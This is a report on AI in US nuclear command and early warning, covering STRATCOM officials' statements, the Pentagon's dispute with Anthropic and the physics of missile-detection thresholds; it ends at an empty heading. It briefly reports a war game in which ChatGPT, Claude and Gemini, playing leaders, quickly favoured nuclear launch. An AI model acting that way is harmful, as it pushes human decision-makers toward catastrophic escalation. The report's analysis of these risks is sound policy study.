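# AI in nuclear command, control and early warning: collecting, processing and sharing data with allies

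## How nuclear command and early warning work

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, command posts and procedures through which a country's leaders control its nuclear forces. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects and assesses a missile attack while the missiles are in flight. Computers have handled some of this work since the 1950s. Military commanders, above all in the United States, now want artificial intelligence to handle more of it, from processing sensor data to sharing the results with allies. Governments keep much of the detail secret, so outsiders rely on official handbooks, testimony to legislatures, released documents and the recollections of former officers, which sometimes conflict.

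### Functions and parts

NC3 must ensure that US nuclear forces can always carry out a launch order from the president, whatever damage the country has suffered, and that a weapon never goes off by accident or without the president's authority. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call this the "always/never" requirement and note that meeting one half makes the other harder to meet.

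The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, divides nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into five functions. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces from sensors, field commanders, secret intelligence and open sources. Planning means preparing and revising options for using nuclear and other forces. Decision-making covers review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons. Force direction means getting orders carried out, including orders to stop, and force management is the everyday work of assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. United States Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates US nuclear forces and has overseen NC3 since 2018, divides the work into three functions,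 "detect", "decide" and "direct". Early warning is part of "detect" and directly informs the decisions made under "decide".

The equipment was built up piecemeal over seven decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, of which a handful matter most for warning. Infrared satellites, currently those of the Space-Based Infrared System, look for the heat of rocket engines. This continuous watch is called overhead persistent infrared, or OPIR. Five large warning radars, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, detect missiles in mid-flight. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA) combines the sensors' reports so that commanders can judge whether an attack is under way. The main command posts are the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon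 and STRATCOM's Global Operations Center in Nebraska, with E-4B and E-6B aircraft ready to take over if an attack destroys them. Hardened communications, including the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, connect leaders and forces in conditions that would disable ordinary networks.

Most of these parts serve conventional as well as nuclear missions, as *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) notes. Specialists call this overlap entanglement.

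### From launch to president

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) follows a Russian missile attack minute by minute from the first launch. Blair was a former missile launch officer, and his timings are his own estimates, not an official schedule. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes much the same order of events, drawing on interviews with Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official. But it takes several timings from Blair, so it is weaker support for his timings than for his order of events.

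About one minute after launch, a satellite detects the hot plume of the rocket, which burns for four to seven minutes. The detection goes immediately to warning teams at STRATCOM, at the Pentagon's command center and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack on North America. By minute four, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten the continent. If confidence is medium or high, the president gets a call, and staff connect whichever advisers they can reach to an emergency conference. That takes until about minute nine. STRATCOM's commander then has roughly a minute to describe the threat and the possible responses.

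Ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, and computers then refine the predicted impact areas. The president can deliberate until about minute 17. The launch procedure takes up the remaining time. The president proves his identity with a code, the Pentagon sends the order, missile crews check it, and US land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads land at about minute 27.

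Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the conference normally starts with advisers trying to confirm what is happening, and more senior people join as the evidence gets stronger. But in a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge would probably bring in the president immediately.

The confidence level at minute four comes from the ITW/AA process, which already combines machine output with human judgement. The U.S. Department of Defense divides the process into four steps. The first is surveillance, in which sensors detect and report an event. The second, correlation, compares the reports with one another and with any intelligence on hostile activity. At the third step, warning, operators check that the information is valid by studying automated displays and talking to the sensor sites by voice. The last step, assessment, is a judgement of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North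 America, that judgement rests on the sensor data and the NORAD commander's interpretation of them. STRATCOM's commander validates missile warnings for other regions.

Early warning relies on dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a warning with two independent sensors that use different physics, normally infrared and radar. A fault or an odd natural event that fools an infrared sensor is unlikely to produce a matching radar track. How much certainty the second sensor adds depends on how independent the two are.

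Accounts differ on whether this confirmation, known as dual phenomenology, is required before the alarm is raised. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline, in which satellite data alone can prompt a call to the president several minutes before any radar can detect the missiles. Officially, two sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give the assessment the highest possible credibility, which is also weaker than a requirement. The public evidence suggests that dual phenomenology strengthens the assessment but is not needed for the first call. Knight-Boyle adds that a president under severe time pressure could decide to launch before the ground radars had reported.

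### How many minutes are left

Long-range missiles fired from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. To respond before the attack damaged its weapons or command system, the United States would have to detect and assess the attack, brief the president, receive a decision and launch within the flight time. The brief reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

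Other estimates are lower. Blair estimates about seven minutes between the end of the briefing and the order. An interactive timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, gives two to three minutes at best, after officers have worked out whether the alarm is false. Analysts get these figures by subtracting the time taken by everything else from half an hour, so small differences in their assumptions can change the results considerably. If submarine-launched missiles arrived after fifteen minutes and the warning process ran at the pace Blair describes, they would land while the president was still deliberating.

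The deadline applies only if the president wants to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos, an option known as launch under attack. The president could also wait, because US submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. A paper by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, says more generally that a president may face pressure to decide within minutes or days and can always keep gathering information, though in some circumstances waiting would leave the country worse off.

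Critics of the option to launch promptly cite several false warnings during the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch within half an hour would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both fast and slow options deters an enemy more effectively. This long-running dispute is relevant to any plan to speed up warning. Software that shortens assessment could leave more time for deliberation, but only if commanders do not use the time saved to decide sooner.

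### Other nuclear-armed states

According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia, like the United States, runs a large system inherited from the Cold War that links hundreds of nodes on the ground, in the air and in space under a single decision-maker. China's system is much simpler, and its engineers can add current technology without fitting it to decades-old hardware. Britain and France depend less on early warning. Both rely chiefly on submarines hidden at sea, and neither has land-based missiles that an attack could destroy before launch, so their leaders don't have to decide how to respond before incoming missiles land. Britain nonetheless hosts one of the five US-linked warning radars, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire.

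Most of the public evidence is American because American institutions release more. The commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) testifies before Congress, congressional researchers and auditors publish on individual programmes, and private groups can request documents. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A companion Nautilus analysis covers STRATCOM's instruction on missile early warning and describes an architecture that depends first on satellites. Comparable Russian or Chinese documents are not public, and American procedures may not hold elsewhere.

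### What is already automatic, and what newer AI would change

Early warning has used automation almost from the start. In the late 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, connected the centers that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles against Soviet bombers. The United States and Canada had also built 57 radar stations across the Arctic, but these could not detect ballistic missiles. The US Air Force therefore built a dedicated missile-warning radar system, complete by 1961, and added infrared satellites in the 1970s. According to Cortino and Murphy, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment last had a major upgrade in the 1980s.

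Officials and analysts apply the term "AI" to at least three kinds of software, which behave and fail differently. One kind, the rule-based system, follows conditions that people have written. Existing warning software is largely rule-based. It generates an alert if the processed data pass a preset threshold, such as a large enough heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Human operators then validate the result, according to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). An engineer can trace an alert to the rule that produced it, and nuclear planners have historically preferred systems they can inspect and verify in this way.

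In machine learning, engineers fit software's behaviour to example data instead of writing out the rules. Mishra and Reiner give the example of NORAD's Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, government and commercial sensors into one picture. Previously, the data sat in separate systems and no one at NORAD could see all of it together. Such software can find patterns that nobody thought to write down. Its reliability depends on how closely the examples resemble the event it must detect, and no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack exist to train it on.

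A language model is a machine-learning system, trained on text, that can summarise, translate, answer questions and operate other software. A hypothetical use in warning would be to condense the intelligence reports that analysts set beside a sensor detection. Saltini and colleagues report that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged with the US nuclear-weapons authorities to test their models on nuclear subjects, and infer that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 is very probably under way. The arrangements are weak evidence for this, because the US laboratories involved design and maintain nuclear weapons but do not run the warning network.

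Nuclear warning has used AI for decades, but mostly in the form of rules and thresholds. Current proposals concern the other two kinds. Blair's timeline gives a rough idea of where they could save time. Satellites already report within about a minute. Better software could sharpen a radar track, but it could not make the first radar detection much earlier, because the missile has to come into the radar's view. That leaves the three minutes or so in which people turn a detection into a confidence level, the minutes it takes to assemble and brief the conference, and the slower monitoring in the days or weeks before any launch.

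General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, was mainly concerned with how people handle data when he addressed military intelligence and computing staff in October 2024. In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) urged them to move from manual data entry to "machine-enabled analysis and visualization" for urgent decisions. He asked for research into unexpected behaviour and errors that might cascade from one AI model to the next, and he ruled out letting AI make the decisions itself. He also admitted that STRATCOM still struggled to use all its data because formats differed between sources and approval to operate new systems took too long.

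## What has been announced and what is known to be in use

Cotton gave that speech on 28 October 2024, and he went into more detail on AI there than in his testimony to Congress five months later. Most of what he asked for concerned data. He said agencies should stop thinking of the information they hold as their own and treat it as "communal assets" for the whole government. He argued that no command would fight a future war alone, and that leaders who drew on unconnected systems might get an incomplete or even contradictory picture. His targets came from the Pentagon's 2020 data strategy, under which data should be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure.

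The two obstacles he named, incompatible formats and slow approvals, have little to do with AI. Software can compare reports from two sources only if it can read both formats. It can run on a military network only after officials grant it an "authority to operate", a formal decision that it is secure enough to connect. A more capable model would not speed up that decision, and might slow it down if officials found its behaviour harder to inspect than a rule-based system's.

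The only kind of AI product Cotton mentioned was the "human-led decision support tools" that STRATCOM was developing to help leaders respond to complex situations under time pressure. He did not name any of these tools, describe the data they would use or say whether anyone had tested them. He also wanted researchers to study cascading errors, unexpected behaviour and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", a phrase he did not define. It could plausibly cover a summary that software writes on an intelligence network, far from any launch system, and that an adviser later repeats to the president. Most uses that officials have described since are indirect in this sense.

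### Where the claim about allies comes from

The idea that STRATCOM wants AI to automate data collection and speed up sharing with allies appears to come from press coverage of this speech. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* includes a sentence saying Cotton "suggested" AI could do this.

Cotton's own words were looser. He called for an end to manual data entry and referred to automated connections to data sources, which supports the first half of the claim if "collection" means moving existing information into a system. He did not propose that AI should direct satellites or radars. He said that AI and machine learning enable "seamless coordination with our global networks of allies and partners", and that sharing information was vital to presenting a united front. He did not say which allies or what information he meant, or what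 the software would do. The remark came in a passage about how technological superiority deters enemies. When he talked about speed, he meant the speed of decisions.

The magazine kept some of this vagueness by writing "could" and "suggested". Without those words, its sentence describes a programme that Cotton never announced.

The following March, Cotton (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The passage on AI does not mention allies. A separate section on allies covers exercises, submarine operations with five allied nations and bomber missions with 35 partner nations, but does not mention AI. A STRATCOM plan for AI-assisted sharing with allies is therefore best treated as an inference from one broad remark. Such sharing may still be sensible, and other parts of the US military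 may be pursuing it, but the STRATCOM texts do not document a plan.

The testimony gives a better indication of how far AI adoption had progressed. Cotton said the command needed data scientists who knew AI and could work with advanced platforms at several levels of classification, and he saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". That wording probably means that adoption had not yet happened on any scale. He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and repeated the commitment to keep a human in the loop.

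### What Correll has said since

Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's deputy, took over the command in late 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* presented him as continuing Cotton's push on technology and quoted him on turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage".

Correll was more cautious in his written answers to senators before his confirmation. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he answered eleven questions about NC3 without mentioning AI, though he promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods", a phrase Cotton had also used. Asked about ITW/AA, the system that combines warning data, he favoured adding real-time data from "non-traditional" sensors to make warnings more accurate. More sources would mean more data to reconcile, which is the usual argument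 for machine learning, but Correll did not make that argument.

Correll's language became stronger in March 2026, when he called AI "integral" to the command's mission in his written statement for a Senate hearing. A year earlier, Cotton had written of "tailored incorporation" for network defence and of a gap still to bridge. The change is evidence that AI had become a higher priority, but it is much weaker evidence of deployment, because the word "integral" does not identify a system or a date. Correll did not mention AI in his spoken opening remarks at the hearing. According to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026), he referred only to "rapid technological change" before turning to threats and new weapons.

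At STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in August 2026, Correll said the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems, among other things, while it replaced its missiles, submarines and bombers. He argued that integration would decide military success more than innovation alone (Salem 2026, *STRATCOM*). He gave no example of an AI system in nuclear use.

He was more specific the same month at a conference in Tampa, part of the series at which Cotton had spoken in 2024. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, he said AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst spotted them, giving the intelligence community more time to warn leaders. He also wanted decision-support and wargaming tools that could model missions quickly, and said space-based sensors and intelligence sources had to be fused to detect threats better.

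The warning in Correll's example differs from the kind that starts when a satellite detects a rocket plume. An analyst looking for signs of change might notice unusual movements at a missile base days before a launch. Analysts have time to check such a finding against other evidence, and a mistake need not set off an emergency conference, so introducing AI here is less risky. It could still affect a nuclear decision, because officers who already expect an attack may be more willing to believe an ambiguous signal.

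Correll also warned that adversaries could use AI to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines" and to produce convincing disinformation at scale, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). Leaders would then have to base decisions on information that opponents were trying to distort. These threats are reasons both for and against his own plans, because a command facing faster attacks has more reason to automate its analysis, but software that takes in more outside material also takes in more of what an enemy has planted there.

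He said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, because programmes often failed to mature and agencies and commands kept intelligence data to themselves. GovCIO Media & Research's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield* reports that Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, told the same conference his toughest challenge was adoption. He meant running AI "in the right enclave" (the right secure network) and giving it the material it needed. Senior officers were still describing much the same problem nearly two years after Cotton had asked for shared data and quicker approvals.

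### Uses outside missile warning

Several uses outside missile warning are better documented or have lower stakes. In the table, "fielded" means in regular use and "tested" means on trial. "Requested" means that officials have asked for the tool or started to build it, and "inferred" means that no official has described the use but it fits what officials have said.

| Use | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
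| Watching NC3 networks for intruders | Tested as a pilot; the part AI plays in it is inferred | Cotton's 2025 testimony |
| Analysing intelligence data | Fielded for conventional operations; requested for strategic warning | A data platform with over 50,000 users; Correll's Tampa speech |
| Mapping activity in the electromagnetic spectrum | Requested; STRATCOM is building an "AI-ready" tool | Correll's written answers |
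| Reporting the status of nuclear forces | Inferred | Cotton's call to end manual data entry |
| Consulting Minuteman III maintenance data | Requested | The Air Force's 2026 search for an AI interface |

The Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which Congress ordered and STRATCOM leads, is the most developed of the nuclear projects. According to Cotton, it is meant to give NC3 a common cybersecurity standard, with monitoring that works on any hardware, adapts to each site or platform and exchanges data with other analytic tools. He wrote separately that protecting these networks over the long term would depend partly on machine learning and advanced analytics. He did not say that the pilot already included either, so his statements do not show that it is a working AI system.

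Network monitoring suits machine learning better than missile warning does. Monitoring software typically learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. Defenders have plenty of normal traffic to train it on, so a shortage of recorded attacks matters less. A false alarm normally only takes up some of an analyst's time. The software would still have few examples of a skilled state intruder on a nuclear network, and an unusual pattern isn't by itself proof of a break-in. Correll wrote that the director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which manages essential NC3 infrastructure, also oversees the sensing and monitoring of these networks through a second post in cyber defence. A STRATCOM tool would therefore have to fit with another organisation's work.

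Intelligence analysis has the clearest record of use, though in conventional war. Stanley (2026) told a House committee that the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform that brings military data together on one display, had more than 50,000 users, from operators in the field up to the president. He said it had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East command's region from weeks to hours, and that his teams had added new sources of intercepted signals. His account does not concern nuclear weapons. But the president has access to the same display as commanders fighting a conventional war, so information processed there could shape his view of a crisis well before he received any missile warning. This is an inference, but such influence would be a clear example of the indirect integration Cotton wanted researchers to study.

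STRATCOM's spectrum tool addresses a narrower problem. STRATCOM leads the US military's work on the electromagnetic spectrum, including jamming and protection against it. Correll told senators that operators could not give forces a full picture of the electromagnetic environment, partly because institutions held information separately. The software, which is still under development, would close some of these gaps. The term "AI-ready" suggests that its builders are organising the data so that AI can be added later.

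Force-status reporting is the weakest entry in the table. Commanders need to know which missiles, aircraft, submarines and communications links are working, and Cotton's testimony puts this information in the "detect" part of NC3 alongside warning data. These reports are structured and repetitive, so they are obvious candidates for reducing manual data entry. Cotton did not suggest this use in either the speech or the testimony, and he named no tool for it.

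The Air Force's interest in maintenance data is easier to explain, because Minuteman III, the current US land-based missile, has to stay in service until its replacement is ready. Cotton reported that 98 per cent of the force was mission capable, but warned of ageing equipment and obsolete parts. Technicians therefore depend on long maintenance records, and an AI interface might help them find the right entry faster. A wrong answer could delay a repair or send someone to the wrong component, but a technician can check it against the original record. The search shows demand for such a tool but does not establish that one exists.

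### Language models on classified networks

The US military has had language models on classified networks since well before most of these statements. In late 2024, Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, became the first major AI developer to reach a deal for such work, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Claude reached military and intelligence users through Amazon's secure cloud and software from the defence contractor Palantir. Anthropic said it was used for analysing intelligence, planning operations and cyberwarfare. In March 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer testified that the use of Claude in operations against Iran was "active right now", according to remarks published by the Office of Senator Mark Kelly.

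Access widened in May 2026, when the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover what the department calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Level 6 handles secret data and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. An earlier platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 for unclassified work.

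These agreements don't show what the models do. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools, beyond broad references to warfighting, intelligence and administration. The military runs many classified networks outside NC3, and a model approved for one that carries intelligence reports has no automatic connection to the system that combines satellite and radar warnings. These accounts are evidence that US forces use language models for secret work, including in a war, but none of them describes a model in the missile-warning chain.

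Paul Dean, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, told the Post that keeping a person in the decision-making loop was not enough if AI had already influenced what that person thought. The Post cited a war game at King's College London in which versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini quickly favoured launching nuclear weapons. The models were playing the leaders, which is very different from summarising reports for an analyst, but the result is a reason to find out what models are contributing to military advice.

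### The hypothetical missile attack

A hypothetical missile attack on the United States figured in the dispute that led the Pentagon to drop Anthropic, though accounts of the exchange differ. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported it. In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to imagine hypersonic missiles flying toward the country. He asked whether the company would refuse to let its models help stop them, given its ban on use in autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract Anthropic had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

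Three days later the Post published an account involving an intercontinental ballistic missile instead, and dated the meeting to January. According to a defence official, Amodei answered roughly that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic denied this version too.

Michael gave his own account on a podcast in March, The Republic reported. In his example, which related to the administration's planned Golden Dome missile defence system, the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said Anthropic agreed to an exception for that case and then to another for drone swarms. He objected to negotiating exceptions one at a time because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years, so he insisted that companies accept "all lawful use".

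Michael's first-hand account makes it fairly certain that the scenario came up. It also supports Anthropic's claim that it was willing to permit missile defence, but does not establish what Amodei said when he first heard the question. Other sources of friction were Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and a dispute over Claude's part in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

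In every version, the question was about shooting down missiles. Nobody described Claude judging whether an attack was real or advising on a nuclear response, and a senior defence official told the Post that no policy under consideration would give AI the decision to use nuclear weapons. But interception and warning are closely related. Correll told senators that STRATCOM and Space Command were working together on what Golden Dome would need, including ITW/AA. Software built to pick out targets for interceptors could therefore use the data that commanders rely on to assess an attack.

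The dispute also tested how easily the military could remove a model it had come to rely on. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Courts disagreed about the designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that in August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for the department's view that there was a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Reuters' *US appeals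 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also covered the ruling. Nuclear command equipment often stays in service for decades, and a commercial model inside it would depend throughout on the kind of supplier relationship that broke down within months in this case.

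## Detecting a missile launch

The ground stations of infrared warning satellites mostly use signal processing and curve fitting to turn a spot of heat into a report of a missile's type, launch point and heading. Machine learning would change some of these steps and leave others largely the same.

### From heat to a launch report

The Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites watched for missile launches from the early 1970s. *Launch Detection Satellite System Engineering Error Analysis* (Beaulieu, Alfriend and Jerardi, 1998), a detailed public account of the system, models its calculations step by step to find which errors mattered most. The US Space Force retired the last two satellites in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), scans the Earth twice as often and with three times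 the sensitivity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Much of its processing is secret, but it has to solve the same problems as DSP.

Each DSP satellite sat in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, and spun once every ten seconds, sweeping an array of more than 6,000 heat-sensitive cells across the visible face of the Earth. When a cell passed over a hot object, it produced a voltage proportional to the object's brightness. Electronics then amplified the signal, filtered out the background and sent the result to the ground.

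Satellites that look for wildfires do something similar, and their methods are public. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) explains that operational fire software compares each point with the statistics of its surroundings, then applies rules to reject sun glint and hot ground. A warm desert raises the average of the whole area, so subtracting that average removes most of the desert's signal but leaves a small, intense source visible. If the remaining signal exceeds a set threshold, the software flags it as a possible detection.

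The position of the cell and the satellite's angle of rotation give a line of sight, which shows direction but not distance. Software then has to link detections from successive sweeps into a track. A missile moves, unlike a fire, and its brightness changes as it climbs.

To identify the missile, the ground system then compared the observed brightness with a library of profiles and picked the best match. Each profile gave the typical brightness, height and distance travelled for one type of missile at every moment of its powered flight.

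Once a profile is chosen, the computer must still estimate six numbers: the time of launch, the latitude, longitude and height of the launch site, the heading, and the "loft", meaning how much steeper or flatter the flight is than usual. For its first guess, it places the launch point where the first line of sight meets the Earth's surface. It assumes that the launch happened 20 seconds before the first detection, because cloud and the gaps between sweeps hide the start of the flight. The direction from the first detection to the last gives a rough heading.

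The computer then calculates what the satellites would have observed if the guess were right, and adjusts the six numbers to reduce the sum of the squared differences between the calculated and actual observations. It repeats this until the answer stops changing. Each observation supplies two angles, so six unknowns require at least three observations. A single DSP satellite needed 20 seconds after its first detection to collect them. Two satellites watching from different positions could produce a more accurate estimate sooner, because their lines of sight cross. Finally, the computer estimates when the engine stopped and follows the missile's unpowered path to a predicted point of impact.

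Beaulieu and colleagues found that errors in the line of sight reduced accuracy the most. At a distance of 36,000 kilometres, an angular error of one ten-thousandth of a radian moves the estimated position by 3.6 kilometres. Small errors in the satellite's orientation can cause this, as can sunlight that heats and slightly warps the sensor. Such an error matters little for detecting whether Russia has launched hundreds of missiles, but a great deal to a commander who wants to destroy a mobile launcher or warn one town. Beaulieu and colleagues had these last two uses in mind.

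### What the radars do

A ground radar sends out radio pulses and measures how long each echo takes to return. An echo from 3,000 kilometres away arrives after about 0.02 seconds. A shift in the echo's frequency, known as the Doppler effect, shows how fast the object is approaching.

The original US warning network used separate radars for searching and tracking, according to Stone and Banner's *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites and Planets*. Modern warning radars steer their beams electronically, so one installation can do both. As with infrared, a computer applies a threshold to the echoes, links the ones that pass and fits a path to them. The fit is easier than with satellite data because the radar measures distance directly and the missile is usually coasting by the time the radar detects it, with gravity determining most of its path.

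Thousands of satellites and pieces of debris also cross the beams. The radars track these as a second task, under a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The system uses the list of known objects to rule most of them out as missiles. Distance is harder to overcome, because radar echoes weaken with its fourth power. An object twice as far away returns one-sixteenth of the signal.

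### Missed launches and false alarms

The STRATCOM instruction defines detection as picking out an event from background noise, such as the aurora and solar glare. It treats deciding whether a missile threatens anyone as a separate step, called discrimination. It says that operators can adjust the rate of mistaken reports, but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

A simple calculation, not based on any real satellite, shows why. Suppose that a sensor has one million pixels and reads each one once a second. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, the computer makes 8.64 × 10¹⁰ threshold tests. Suppose too that when nothing is there, the readings vary randomly around an average, following a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Engineers measure this variation in standard deviations, or sigmas. The table gives the number of times a day that noise alone would exceed each threshold,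 and the chance that a single reading would detect a faint source with a true strength of 6 sigma.

| Threshold | False exceedances a day | Chance of catching the faint source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sigma | About 2.7 million | 98% |
| 5 sigma | About 25,000 | 84% |
| 6 sigma | About 85 | 50% |
| 7 sigma | About one every nine days | 16% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 sigma removes nearly all the false exceedances, but the sensor then misses the faint source half the time. Keeping the 5-sigma threshold but requiring two exceedances in a row from the same pixel misses it less often. Random noise would pass both tests fewer than three times a year. The faint source would pass both 71 per cent of the time, and the report would come only a second later. Working software also has to allow for a missile that moves into a neighbouring pixel, which lets a little more noise through.

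This works because the calculation multiplies one small probability by another, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Errors from electronic noise are nearly independent, but those from sunlit cloud and fires are not. A cloud edge bright enough to pass the test in one second will almost certainly pass it in the next. If ten such sources appeared in a day and each had a 90 per cent chance of persisting, the second test would remove only one of them on average. Albon notes that DSP satellites detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions as well as missiles.

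Sensor noise is hardly an obstacle to detecting a large missile. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates that the signal from an intercontinental missile's plume, seen from geostationary orbit, would be about 780,000 times stronger than the noise. The signal from the airframe of an SR-71, a very fast American spy plane, would be 7.8 times stronger, and a civilian jet's would be too weak to distinguish from the noise. These are modelled values that make no allowance for cloud, but the missile's margin is so large that the hard part of nuclear warning is distinguishing a missile from other bright sources.

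The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* quotes Mike Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief, as saying that hypersonic weapons are 10 to 20 times dimmer than the targets US geostationary satellites normally track. In the illustrative sensor, a 60-sigma source dimmed by that much would fall to between 3 and 6 sigma, where detection depends on the chosen threshold. The same modelling study estimates that moving the sensor closer, to a low orbit, gives a gain of about 900 to one.

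The choice also depends on what the warning is for. Hayes explains that commanders in regional wars have adopted a policy of "assured" warning, under which they accept more false reports in return for speed because short-range missiles arrive so quickly. Strategic warning, however, has to be unambiguous. The same satellites serve both purposes, so a filter tuned for one may be wrong for the other.

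### Where machine learning could help

Clutter suppression is the use of AI closest to what existing filters do. A trained network can estimate the background, including cloud edges, and subtract it from the image. For faint targets, a network can mark the pixels that probably belong to an object by using its shape and surroundings, which a brightness threshold ignores.

Classification comes later, when there is a track to examine. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and looking for odd patterns in sensor readings that indicate a fault. The signature comparison is close to the profile matching that DSP's ground stations did in the 1990s. Machine learning would improve on that method only if it handled the variation between real flights better than a stored average curve does.

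Software could also decide where to point other sensors, a task known as cueing. Beaulieu and colleagues wanted better estimates from DSP partly to cue Patriot and Aegis missile defences. A bad cue wastes some of a radar's time, which is usually a minor problem. A less obvious problem arises if the radar also lowers its detection threshold where the satellite has reported something, because its detection is then no longer fully independent confirmation.

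Estimating the launch point and heading is the step that has the least to gain from AI. Geometry and the laws of motion already describe the problem well. If engineers know how large the measurement errors are, they can use the least-squares method to calculate both the estimate and its uncertainty, whereas a neural network doesn't automatically provide the uncertainty.

The Pentagon still sees gaps in its tools for identifying space and missile threats. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software to do this work. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that existing tools have trouble separating objects that are close together and keeping their models of threats up to date. The unit wanted alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within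 two. These targets come from a request for proposals, so they don't show what the Pentagon's current tools can do.

Not every improvement in the ground stations involves AI. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, has announced new software called FORGE that offers longer tracking and faster detection, but the announcement does not mention machine learning. According to an older U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet, improved processing software made SBIRS reports more accurate while reducing the number of staff.

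### The case for a learned filter

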